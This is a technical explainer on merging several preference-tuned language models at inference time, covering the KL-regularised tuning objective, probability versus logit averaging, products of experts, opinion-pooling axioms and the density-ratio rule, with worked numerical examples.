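# Combining several preference-tuned language models at inference time

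## What preference tuning produces, and why one would combine the results

Developers usually finish a language model with preference tuning, which trains it to give answers that score higher on some quality people care about, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. Suppose a developer tunes one copy of a model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Some users will want mostly helpfulness, some mostly harmlessness, and many an even balance, which neither model provides alone. The developer can combine the two at inference time by running both on the same prompt and merging their predictions as they generate the answer. This requires no further training, and users can change how much each model contributes from one prompt to the next.

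*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) gives an example of how the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness changes a model's answer to the prompt "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?" With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed animals from ducks to bears. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and advised checking local law and getting a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused. (This was a single model that reads the weights in its prompt, which is one of the alternatives to combining models.) The two qualities often conflict in this way. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, note that in a widely used set of assistant dialogues, harmless answers are generally not informative, and vice versa.

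### From logits to the probability of a response

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If z_v is the logit of token v, then

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits changes nothing, because the extra factor appears above and below the line and cancels. So a logit is the token's log-probability up to a constant shared by all tokens at that step, and a method that averages logits is in effect averaging log-probabilities.

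The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it:

π(y | x) = π(y_1 | x) · π(y_2 | x, y_1) · … · π(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_{T−1}).

The last token, y_T, marks the end of the response. The product of the token probabilities gets very small (for 200 tokens with probability one half each, it is less than 10⁻⁶⁰), so one adds their logarithms instead.

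### The objective of preference tuning

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard approach to preference tuning. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model maps a prompt x and a complete response y to a single number, r(x, y). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual statistical model of such choices, the probability that a person prefers y_1 to y_2 is σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). If y_1 scores 2 points higher than y_2, this probability is about 88%. Because the probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt.

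The developer then looks for the model π that maximises, on average over prompts,

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the expected reward of the responses that π generates. In the second term, π_ref is the reference model, from which tuning starts. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as π shifts probability onto responses that are rare under π_ref. The KL strength β weights this penalty, so a larger β keeps π closer to π_ref.

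The penalty is there because the reward model is only a proxy. According to Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*, it keeps the tuned model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the output from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution, and nearly everything about combining tuned models starts from it:

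π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Dividing by Z(x), the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, makes the probabilities add up to one. The best model is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Suppose the hunting question has only three possible answers: the plain list, the list with legal advice, and the refusal. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a harmlessness reward scores them 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the best model's probabilities are about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. At β = 0.5, they are about 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, so the refusal becomes the most likely answer.

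The proof is short. For a given prompt, the objective is the average under π of r − β log(π/π_ref). Solving the formula for the reward gives r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Substitute this, π_ref cancels, and what remains is

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π_r, so π_r maximizes the objective. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) states the result in this form, which also shows that any other model's objective is below the maximum by exactly β times its KL divergence from π_r.

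Adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt leaves the solution π_r unchanged because Z(x) absorbs it, so it doesn't matter that human comparisons leave this constant undetermined. A response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability however high its reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, makes this point about the penalty.

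Nobody can compute π_r directly, because Z(x) runs over every possible response. Developers approach it by training, and two methods dominate the literature on combination. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm. The current model generates responses, each response gets its reward minus β times its log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses likelier, over and over. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, does without a separate reward model. It puts the expression for r above into the Bradley–Terry formula, where Z(x) cancels because both answers share a prompt. That leaves a loss on the preferred answer y_w and the rejected answer y_l which involves only the two models' probabilities:

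−log σ( β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is called the implicit reward. Up to a constant for each prompt, it is the reward for which the tuned model is optimal.

PPO and DPO thus aim at the same kind of optimum, but in practice neither reaches it. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, attribute this to finite model capacity and imperfect optimisation, and they treat a tuned model as representing its implicit reward rather than the reward its developer intended. That seems the safer interpretation. Any theorem that assumes perfectly tuned models describes real ones only approximately.

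### Several objectives at once

With M objectives there are M reward functions r_1, …, r_M, and a user's balance is a list of weights w_1, …, w_M, normally non-negative and summing to one. The weighted objective replaces the single reward with Σ_i w_i r_i(x, y) and keeps the KL penalty. Its solution follows from the formula above:

π_w(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( Σ_i w_i r_i(x, y) / β ).

This is the distribution that a developer would get by training perfectly on the combined objective, and the natural target for any method that skips the training. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) pose the problem of generating responses that are optimal for the weighted reward, given the tuned models but no access to the reward functions. This may be possible because each tuned model's density ratio to the reference model encodes its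 reward.

No single model is best for all weightings of the objectives. One result dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of results that no other result dominates, so moving along it to improve one objective worsens another. Lee and colleagues explain that training on a weighted sum of rewards, with all weights positive, gives a point on the front, because any model that dominated it would have a higher sum. Their argument considers only reward. When training includes a KL penalty, closeness to the reference model acts as another objective.

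The sharpness of the trade-off depends as much on the reward models as on the task. Lee and colleagues trained on summaries of Reddit posts with rewards for summary quality and faithfulness, which turned out to be nearly independent, so there was little trade-off between them. Gupta and colleagues also worked with summaries of Reddit posts, but their rewards conflicted because one favoured comprehensive summaries and the other concise ones.

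### Measuring a set of trade-offs

To compare methods, researchers usually vary the weights on the objectives. For two objectives, they typically test eleven weightings, from (0, 1) to (1, 0). With each weighting, they generate answers to a set of test prompts and score them with a reward model for each objective. They then plot each weighting as a point on a chart, with helpfulness on one axis, for example, and harmlessness on the other.

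Hypervolume measures how much of the chart the dots cover. Each dot is one corner of a rectangle, and the opposite corner is a fixed reference point, which *Panacea* (2024) places below and to the left of all the dots. The hypervolume is the area of the staircase shape these rectangles form together. With three objectives, it is a volume. For dots at (4, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4) and a reference point at (0, 0), the hypervolume is 11. Adding a dot at (2, 2) doesn't change it, because (3, 3) dominates that dot. Hypervolume depends on the reference point, so values from different papers are generally not comparable.

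Unlike hypervolume, the mean inner product depends on which weights produced which dot. The inner product for a weighting is the sum of each objective's weight times the reward obtained on it, and the mean is taken over all the weightings. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment (2026)* uses it to measure how well the output follows the user's preferences. If the three dots above came from the weightings (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) in that order, the inner products are 4, 3 and 4, with a mean of about 3.7. If the first and last dots are swapped, so that asking for helpfulness brings harmlessness and vice versa, the hypervolume is still 11, but the mean inner product drops to about 1.7.

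The two measures can rank methods differently in practice. In *PARM*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on helpfulness and harmlessness with Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. GenARM, which steers a frozen model with a separate reward model for each objective, had a higher hypervolume than multi-objective decoding (MOD), the logit-averaging method of Shi and colleagues (99.34 against 89.96), but a lower mean inner product (0.80 against 2.15). GenARM's results covered more of the chart but matched the requested weights less well.

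Faults in the reward models used for scoring also affect both measures. Lee and colleagues rescored their generated answers with reward models not used in training. Their own method stayed ahead, but Rewards-in-Context, which writes target reward values into the prompt, scored far worse than it had under the original reward models, where it did well. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that higher rewards alone do not show that a method is better, because a model can over-optimise a reward.

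### The alternatives to combining predictions

The most direct alternative is to train a new model on the weighted reward for every weighting, but the number of models grows quickly. With weights in steps of a tenth, two objectives require 11 models, three require 66 and four require 286. A second option is to train one model on many weightings, with the weights as part of its input. A third, known as rewarded soups, is to tune one model per objective and average their parameters in proportion to the weights, which yields a single merged model to run. Combining predictions also starts from one tuned model per objective but leaves their parameters unchanged.

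| Approach | Models to train | Models to run at each token | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | One per weighting | One | A training signal for every objective |
| Weights as input | One | One | A training signal for every objective |
| Parameter averaging | One per objective | One, after merging | Same architecture and same starting parameters |
| Combining tuned models' predictions | One per objective | One per objective | Same tokenizer |

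Training a single model can take less compute than training specialists to combine. On one helpfulness–harmlessness task, Lee and colleagues measured 101.94 GPU hours for retraining for eleven weightings, 18.53 for training two specialists for parameter averaging, and 8.95 for training their single model, which takes the weights in its prompt. A developer who starts from nothing, has all the reward functions and knows the objectives in advance therefore has good reason to train one such model.

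The case for combining tuned models is strongest in three situations. The models may already exist, perhaps from different groups that never released their data or rewards. The list of objectives may grow, in which case the developer can tune one more model for each new objective and leave the others unchanged. Or the developer may want to try many balances between objectives before paying to train a model for any of them.

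Large developers often solve a related problem during training instead. Lambert reports that several recent training recipes first build specialist models, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4, and then train one final model to imitate them all. Running only the final model saves compute, but the balance among the specialists is set during training, so the user can't choose it.

### Two kinds of component

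A combination at inference time can use tuned language models or reward models. A tuned model gives a probability for every possible next token and could write the whole answer by itself. A reward model only gives scores, so it has to guide something else, usually a single frozen language model, by shifting its predictions towards higher-scoring text.

The rewards in the formula for π_w can come from either a reward model or a tuned model's log-ratio, but the two raise different practical difficulties. A tuned model gives its predictions token by token, as generation requires, whereas an ordinary reward model scores finished responses. *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) explains that using such a reward model during generation means either scoring partial responses, which is inaccurate, or completing the response for every candidate token, which takes a lot of computation. Autoregressive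 reward models, which are built as language models and score each token as it is generated, are one way to avoid this problem. The advantage of reward models is that they can be smaller than the model they guide. Lin and colleagues used a reward model with seven billion parameters to guide a frozen model with 65 billion, so they did not have to tune the large model.

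## Averaging probabilities, averaging logits and multiplying experts

To merge two tuned models' predictions, the developer needs a rule for combining their probabilities for each token into one. The simplest rules are to average the probabilities, average the logits or multiply the probabilities. These can give quite different results from the same two models.

### The three rules

Write π_i(v) for model i's probability of token v, given the prompt and the text so far. Let the weights w_1, …, w_M be non-negative and sum to one. The probability average, also known as a mixture, is

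A(v) = Σ_i w_i π_i(v).

A weighted average of the models' next-token probabilities already sums to one over the vocabulary, so it needs no normalising. One can also sample from this distribution without computing the average, by picking model i with probability w_i and drawing the token from that model alone.

The logit average takes the weighted mean of the models' logits and applies the softmax. Because model i's logits are its log-probabilities plus a shared constant c_i, the mean is

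Σ_i w_i z_{i,v} = Σ_i w_i log π_i(v) + Σ_i w_i c_i.

The last sum does not depend on v, and the softmax cancels it. The result is

G(v) = Π_i π_i(v)^{w_i} / Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerator over the vocabulary. This is the weighted geometric mean of the models' probabilities, normalised. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, use the same cancellation. They add one small model's logits to those of a large model and subtract another's, so that the large model "forgets" chosen information, and they show that this amounts to multiplying and dividing probabilities.

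A product of experts multiplies the models' probabilities, each raised to a chosen power λ_i, and normalises:

P(v) = Π_i π_i(v)^{λ_i} / Z′.

The plain product sets every power to one, which is the same as adding the logits. The logit average is the product of experts with non-negative powers that sum to one. All these formulas also apply to whole responses y in place of tokens v, but combining token by token generally gives a different distribution over responses.

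### An example over three tokens

Suppose the reference model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Helpfulness tuning multiplies these by 1, 2 and 4, and harmlessness tuning multiplies them by 1, 2 and 0.25. The table shows the two tuned models' normalised probabilities and the result of combining them under each rule with equal weights.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
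| Reference model | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Tuned for helpfulness | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| Tuned for harmlessness | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 |
| Probability average | 0.432 | 0.432 | 0.135 |
| Logit average | 0.462 | 0.462 | 0.077 |
| Plain product | 0.493 | 0.493 | 0.014 |

The rules differ most on token 3, which helpfulness tuning made more likely and harmlessness tuning made less likely. The probability average takes the midpoint of its two probabilities, 0.250 and 0.020. The other two rules combine the ratios of token 3's probability to token 1's, which are 2/3 under the helpfulness model and 1/24 under the harmlessness model. The logit average takes the geometric mean of these ratios, 1/6, and the plain product multiplies them to give 1/36.

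Averaging raw logits gives the same numbers, even when the two models' logits are at quite different levels. Suppose the helpfulness model's logits are 2.02, 2.02 and 1.61, and the harmlessness model's are −1.71, −1.71 and −4.89. Their averages are 0.15, 0.15 and −1.64. The gap of 1.79 between the first and last is the logarithm of 6, so token 3 is again 1/6 as likely as token 1.

Tokens 1 and 2 tie under every rule because each tuned model gives them equal probabilities. They tie under the plain product even though both kinds of tuning doubled token 2's probability relative to token 1's, because the product also includes the reference model's higher probability for token 1 twice. Dividing out the reference model corrects this double counting.

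### Total weight and sharpness

The plain product of M models is the distribution given by their equal-weight logit average, raised to the power M and renormalised. In the example, squaring the ratios 6 : 6 : 1 gives 36 : 36 : 1. More generally, if the powers λ_i are non-negative and sum to Λ, the product of experts is the logit average with weights λ_i/Λ, sampled at temperature 1/Λ. Sampling at temperature T divides the logits by T before the softmax, so a low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. Adding two models' logits is therefore the same as averaging them and halving the temperature.

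A developer who always picks the most likely next token will get the same text from the logit average and the plain product, because raising probabilities to a positive power does not change their order. The total weight matters only when the developer samples.

Combining two copies of the reference model shows the effect most clearly. Either kind of average returns the original probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the plain product gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The product is much more confident even though the second copy added no information.

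This extra confidence is sometimes right. Hinton (1999), in *Products of Experts*, proposed multiplying models that each capture one constraint on the data. In one example, one expert checks that the tenses in a sentence agree and another checks that the verb agrees in number with its subject. Suppose there are four candidate sentences, one correct on both counts, one only on tense, one only on number and one on neither. Each expert gives 0.45 to each of the two sentences that satisfy its constraint and 0.05 to each of the others. The fully correct sentence gets 0.45 from the probability average, 0.56 from the logit average and 0.81 from the plain product. A probability average can never give a sentence more than the most confident expert does. This is Hinton's main complaint about mixtures, since mixing makes distributions vaguer and each component would have to be nearly right by itself.

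Hinton's experts, however, are partial models trained together so that their product fits the data. In *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, Hinton (2002) notes that when experts are trained separately, one has to raise each distribution to a fractional power before multiplying. This applies to preference-tuned models, because each is already a complete language model with its own level of confidence. Multiplying their distributions without fractional powers will usually make the result overconfident, so weights that sum to one are the safer default.

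Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) depart from that default in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* by letting the weights take any real values. If the weights sum to more than one, the combination puts even more probability on its most likely outputs. A negative weight reverses the contribution of a model whose scores run opposite to the intended goal.

### The veto

If one model gives a token almost no probability, a product suppresses that token whatever the other models predict. Suppose the harmlessness model in the example lowers token 3 from 0.020 to 0.0001 and splits the remaining probability equally between the other two tokens. The logit average for token 3 drops from 0.077 to 0.006, and the plain product drops from 0.014 to less than 0.0001. The probability average only drops from 0.135 to 0.125, and it can't go lower because it always includes half of the helpfulness model's 0.250.

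Multiplying the models' probabilities lets any one model suppress a token by giving it almost no probability. This is the main attraction of products for a developer who wants a harmlessness model to block dangerous text. With a probability average, a model that carries half the weight can at most halve the chance of a dangerous token. But in a product, a model tuned hard for helpfulness may give the opening words of a refusal almost no probability, and so suppress refusals just as effectively. A model that is poor at some subject, such as chemical names, can also suppress the correct word.

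The weights weaken the veto but do not remove it. With weights of 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on harmlessness, a harmlessness probability of 0.0001 still leaves token 3 with 0.129 in the logit average. An exact zero rules a token out at any positive weight, because zero raised to any positive power is zero. The softmax never produces an exact zero from finite logits, but many sampling settings discard unlikely tokens. If a developer applies such a filter to each model before combining them, a token that any one model discards becomes impossible. If no token passes every model's filter, the product is zero everywhere and cannot be normalised. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) rules out this case by requiring every input probability to be positive.

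### Generalised means

The two kinds of average belong to one family. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, study the generalised mean

Φ_τ(y) = [ Σ_i w_i π_i(y)^τ ]^{1/τ} / Z,

where the number τ sets how much the smallest probabilities count. At τ = 1 this is the probability average. As τ approaches 0 it becomes the logit average, which Chan and colleagues call the product. At the extremes only the smallest or the largest of the models' probabilities matters. With equal weights, the two tuned models from the example give the following.

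| τ | Rule | Tokens 1 and 2, each | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | Minimum | 0.487 | 0.026 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.479 | 0.043 |
| 0 | Logit average | 0.462 | 0.077 |
| 1 | Probability average | 0.432 | 0.135 |
| 2 | Quadratic mean | 0.416 | 0.169 |
| +∞ | Maximum | 0.398 | 0.203 |

The plain product gave token 3 a probability of 0.014, less than even the minimum rule gave it. The product is outside the family because its weights sum to two.

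Chan and colleagues prove that each member of the family is the best compromise between the models for one particular way of measuring distance. The measure is the α-divergence,

D_α(q ‖ p) = [ 1 − Σ_y q(y)^α p(y)^{1−α} ] / (α(1 − α)),

which is zero when q and p are the same and positive otherwise. As α approaches 1 it becomes KL(q ‖ p), and as α approaches 0 it becomes KL(p ‖ q). The theorem states that the distribution Φ with the smallest weighted sum Σ_i w_i D_α(Φ ‖ π_i) is the generalised mean with τ = 1 − α, and that no other distribution does as well.

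Chan and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier for the proof, but there is a shorter route. Let m(y) be the generalised mean before normalising, so that Φ_τ = m/Z. By definition Σ_i w_i π_i(y)^{1−α} = m(y)^{1−α}. The weighted sum of divergences is therefore

[ 1 − Σ_y Φ(y)^α m(y)^{1−α} ] / (α(1 − α)) = constant + Z^{1−α} · D_α(Φ ‖ Φ_τ),

where the constant does not involve Φ. The remaining term is smallest, at zero, when Φ equals Φ_τ.

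The logit average minimises Σ_i w_i KL(Φ ‖ π_i), which is infinite if Φ gives any probability to a response that some model rules out, so any one model can veto a response. The probability average minimises Σ_i w_i KL(π_i ‖ Φ), which is infinite if Φ rules out a response that some model can produce. Chan and colleagues therefore describe the rules with τ ≤ 0 as seeking consensus and those with τ > 0 as seeking coverage.

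The theorem leaves the choice of divergence to the developer, but preference tuning gives a reason to choose KL(Φ ‖ π_i). A model's shortfall on a tuning objective is β times its KL divergence, in this direction, from the optimal model for that objective. If each π_i is exactly optimal for its own objective and all of them used the same β, the logit average over whole responses minimizes the weighted total of shortfalls.

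### Why a probability average cannot beat its best component

Suppose a task has a set C of correct responses to a given prompt, and a system answers by sampling one response. Its expected accuracy is the total probability it gives to C. For a probability average over whole responses, that is

Σ_{y∈C} Σ_i w_i π_i(y) = Σ_i w_i Σ_{y∈C} π_i(y) ≤ max_i Σ_{y∈C} π_i(y).

The middle expression is the weighted mean of the models' own accuracies, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. The same holds after averaging over prompts, as long as the weights stay fixed. Chan and colleagues give this argument, which fits the description of a mixture as picking a model at random and using its answer.

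The proof applies to any reward, not just accuracy. The expected reward under a probability average is the weighted mean of the components' expected rewards. On a chart of helpfulness against harmlessness, changing the weights between two specialists therefore only moves the result along the straight line between them. If the specialists score (4, 1) and (1, 4), an even mixture scores (2.5, 2.5), and no weighting can reach (3, 3), which a model trained on both objectives might. This is a serious limitation when the goal is to approach the Pareto front.

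The bound applies only to sampled responses, so a system that picks the most likely answer can exceed it. Suppose two models each assign probability 0.4 to the right answer and 0.6 to a wrong answer, but their wrong answers differ. Their average assigns 0.4 to the right answer and 0.3 to each wrong one. Sampling from the average is correct 40% of the time, as the bound requires, but picking the most likely answer is correct every time.

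The bound also assumes an average over whole responses. Chan and colleagues use the bound to explain why earlier systems that averaged two models' token probabilities did worse than the better model when the two differed widely in accuracy. Their explanation is plausible, but the bound doesn't strictly apply to these systems, because averaging at each token produces a different distribution over responses.

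Products have no such ceiling. In the example with two different wrong answers, each model gives the other's wrong answer zero probability, so either form of product gives the right answer all the probability. But a product can also give the right answer less probability than either model does. If both models give 0.6 to the same wrong answer, the plain product lowers the right answer from 0.4 to 0.31, while the logit average leaves it at 0.4. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, consensus-based rules did better than probability averages on most tasks.

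The logit average does have a guarantee of another kind, which Hinton states for any true distribution P:

KL(P ‖ G) = Σ_i w_i KL(P ‖ π_i) − log(1/Z) ≤ Σ_i w_i KL(P ‖ π_i).

Here Z is the sum of the geometric means before normalising. It is at most one, because a geometric mean never exceeds the corresponding arithmetic mean. In the three-token example Z is 0.929, so the logit average is closer to P than the two models are on average, by 0.074, whatever P is. The probability average is also at least as close as the models are on average, but its margin depends on P. The probability average does better when the models give the true next token very different probabilities, and the logit average does better when they give it similar ones. Neither average is guaranteed to improve on the best single model.

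### Opinion pooling and its axioms

Long before language models, statisticians studied the same rules as ways to merge several experts' probabilities for the same events. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviews this literature, and Hinton credits it with the idea of averaging log-probabilities. Statisticians call the probability average linear pooling, the logit average geometric or logarithmic pooling, and the plain product a form of multiplicative pooling. They developed much of the theory by stating axioms that a good rule should satisfy and finding which rules satisfy them.

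Dietrich and List report the theorem that, with more than two possible outcomes, averaging probabilities (linear pooling) is the only kind of rule that satisfies both eventwise independence and unanimity preservation. Eventwise independence requires that the combined probability of an event depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event. Unanimity preservation requires that if all experts give the same distribution, the combination be that distribution. For language models, eventwise independence means that the combined probability that the next word starts a refusal depends only on the total probability each model gives such words. Multiplying the models' probabilities violates eventwise independence because normalising makes the result depend on every other token.

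Dietrich and List regard eventwise independence as a democratic principle that does little to ensure that the result reflects the experts' evidence. *Support for Geometric Pooling* also cites an impossibility result against linear pooling. When the experts start from a common prior, linear pooling with positive weights cannot match the answer of an ideal Bayesian observer who treats their announced probabilities as data, except in trivial cases. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* reports that linear pooling is still the most common rule in applications such as meteorology and economics, where it often beats more elaborate rules that overfit.

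The axiom that favours the logit average is external Bayesianity, which the statistician Albert Madansky proposed in 1964. Suppose new evidence arrives that everyone interprets in the same way, as a factor L(v) by which to multiply the probability of each outcome before normalising. As Genest, McConway and Schervish explain in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (1986), Madansky called a rule externally Bayesian if it makes no difference whether the experts update first and pool afterwards or the other way round. The logit average passes because

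Π_i [π_i(v) L(v)]^{w_i} = L(v)^{Σ_i w_i} · Π_i π_i(v)^{w_i},

and the weights sum to one, so the evidence counts exactly once. Under certain regularity conditions, Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, showed that no other rule passes. Dietrich and List are less impressed by this uniqueness, as they find the additional conditions technical and not compelling in themselves.

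Suppose the evidence in the three-token example halves the probability of token 3 relative to the other tokens. The logit average gives token 3 a probability of 0.040 whether the update comes before or after pooling. The probability average gives 0.077 if the update comes first and 0.073 if pooling comes first. The plain product gives 0.003 if the update comes first and 0.007 if pooling comes first, because updating both models before multiplying them counts the evidence twice.

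This axiom applies directly to preference tuning, because ideal tuning also multiplies by a factor and normalises, with exp(r/β) in place of L(v). If a developer wants to add a new objective, such as brevity, to a set of tuned models, external Bayesianity over whole responses guarantees that tuning every model for brevity and then combining them gives the same result as combining them first and then tuning the combination.

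Multiplicative pooling assumes that each expert holds private information and that the experts share only a common background. Dietrich and List argue that evidence reaching one expert before pooling should then have the same effect as the same evidence reaching the whole group afterwards. They call this condition individualwise Bayesianity and prove that only multiplicative rules satisfy it. Unanimity preservation no longer makes sense here. If two experts start from even odds and separate evidence brings each of them to 0.9, their combined evidence justifies a probability above 0.9, and the plain product gives 0.988.

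Tuned models share everything they inherited from the reference model, which supports averaging, but each also learns something from its own preference data, which supports multiplying. When experts have a common prior, Dietrich and List's multiplicative rule divides out the extra copies of it, and the reference model could serve as that prior here. However, they warn that multiplying is also unjustified when the experts' private information is correlated.

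Wang and colleagues calculate how much correlation between experts can reduce the accuracy of pooling. They assume questions with two possible answers and equally good experts, whose log-odds for the right answer follow a joint normal distribution. If those log-odds have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, a single expert picks the right answer 84% of the time. Pooling the log-odds of ten uncorrelated experts raises this to 99.9%. If the correlation between experts is 0.5, ten of them reach only 91%, and adding more cannot raise accuracy above about 92%.

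## Density ratios: reading each tuned model as a reward

The plain product of several tuned models counts the reference model once for every model in the product. Averaging the logits removes the extra copies, but with two objectives it also halves the effect of each. The formula for the optimal tuned model gives a more general rule that counts the reference model once and lets the developer choose the strength of each objective. The developer recovers a reward from each tuned model, adds the rewards with the chosen weights, and turns the sum back into probabilities.

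### Deriving the rule

If tuning for objective i reached its optimum, the formula for the optimal model, solved for the reward, gives

r_i(x, y) = β log[π_i(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z_i(x).

The first term is the implicit reward, β times the logarithm of the density ratio π_i/π_ref. Anyone who can run the two models can compute it without seeing the reward model or the preference data. The second term, which comes from normalising, is the same for every response to a given prompt.

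The target for the weighted objective is π_ref · exp(Σ_i w_i r_i/β), normalised. Substituting the expression for r_i turns the exponent into

Σ_i w_i log(π_i/π_ref) + Σ_i w_i log Z_i(x).

The KL strength β has cancelled. The second sum doesn't depend on the response, so normalising removes it, and what remains is

π_w ∝ π_ref · Π_i (π_i/π_ref)^{w_i} = π_ref^{1 − Σ_i w_i} · Π_i π_i^{w_i}.

Hamidieh and colleagues use the rule in this form to predict what training on a new reward would produce. In terms of logits, the rule takes the reference model's logits and adds w_i times the change that each kind of tuning made to them. The derivation is for whole responses, so applying the rule at each token, as the methods below do, is an approximation.

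When the weights sum to one, the exponent of π_ref is zero, so the developer doesn't need to run the reference model. Each tuned model already contains one factor of π_ref, and weights that sum to one keep one factor in total. Averaging the tuned models' logits with these weights gives exactly the policy that optimizes the training objective.

### Dividing out the extra copies

Suppose the developer in the three-token example applies both rewards at full strength, with both weights set to one. The rule then gives π_1 · π_2/π_ref. The factors from helpfulness tuning (1, 2 and 4) and harmlessness tuning (1, 2 and 0.25) multiply to 1, 4 and 1. Applying these to the reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives 0.6, 1.2 and 0.1 before normalising.

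| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain product, π_1 · π_2 | 0.493 | 0.493 | 0.014 |
| Corrected product, π_1 · π_2/π_ref | 0.316 | 0.632 | 0.053 |

Token 2, the only one that both objectives favour, now wins clearly instead of tying with token 1.

The logit average also ties tokens 1 and 2, but in this case the tie is correct. With weights of one half, the combined reward only doubles token 2's probability relative to token 1's, which exactly offsets the reference model's higher probability for token 1. Giving both rewards full weight is equivalent to averaging them evenly and halving the KL strength. In general, the ratios between the weights set the balance between objectives, and the sum of the weights sets how far the result moves from the reference model.

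A total weight above one is risky because π_ref then has a negative exponent, so the rule divides by its probabilities and can amplify small errors on unlikely tokens. Suppose the reference model gives a nonsensical token a probability of 10⁻⁶, and imperfect training has raised this to 10⁻⁵ in every tuned model. Combining two of these models at full weight gives the token an unnormalised probability of 10⁻⁴, and combining four gives 10⁻², which is large enough to affect the text.

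### When the assumptions fail

The derivation divides every tuned model's probabilities by those of the same reference model. If the tuned models started from different reference models, their logit average is still optimal for the weighted reward, but the KL penalty then measures distance from the logit average of the starting models. This may be harmless if the starting models are similar. A developer who wants to stay close to one particular model has to run each tuned model and its own starting model, then add the log-ratios to the chosen model's logits.

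The models must also have been trained with the same KL strength. If model i was trained with β_i and the target uses β, its exponent becomes w_i β_i/β. Suppose the helpfulness model was trained with β_1 = 0.1 and the harmlessness model with β_2 = 0.2. An equal logit average then gives helpfulness twice the weight of harmlessness, because the weaker penalty let the helpfulness model move further from the reference model for the same reward. To weight the rewards equally, the exponents should be in the ratio 1 : 2. Choosing β = Σ_i w_i β_i, here 0.15, makes them one third and two thirds, which sum to 1, so the reference model still drops out.

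Different reward scales cause a similar problem. If helpfulness scores vary by ten points between answers and harmlessness scores by one, helpfulness determines most of the rankings under equal weights. Training on the weighted sum would have the same problem, but it is harder to correct when combining models that are already tuned. Each tuned model depends on its reward r_i and KL strength β only through the ratio r_i/β. Doubling both gives the same model, so the reward scale can't be recovered from the model alone.

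Some training recipes discard the scale of the reward. Hamidieh and colleagues found this in two of their own sets of models, where a model trained on a combined reward moved about as far from the reference model as one trained on a single reward. Combining separately tuned models gave a smaller shift, because weakly correlated log-ratios partly cancel when averaged. The average of two uncorrelated log-ratios of equal size is only about 0.71 times as large as either one. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore multiply the combined log-ratio by a factor γ that restores its typical size, about 1.41 in this example. At the level of whole responses, this is the same as dividing the KL strength by γ.

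### Is the implicit reward the intended one?

The remaining assumption is that training reached its optimum, which it never quite does. But Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, point out that any tuned model is exactly optimal for its own implicit reward. This is true even of a model produced by supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers and uses no reward.

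The density-ratio rule is therefore always optimal for the weighted sum of implicit rewards. How well it serves the developer depends on whether those implicit rewards match the intended ones, which has to be tested experimentally.

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares implicit and explicit reward models trained from the same language models, on the same preference data and with the same loss. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, while an implicit one uses the probabilities of the response's tokens.

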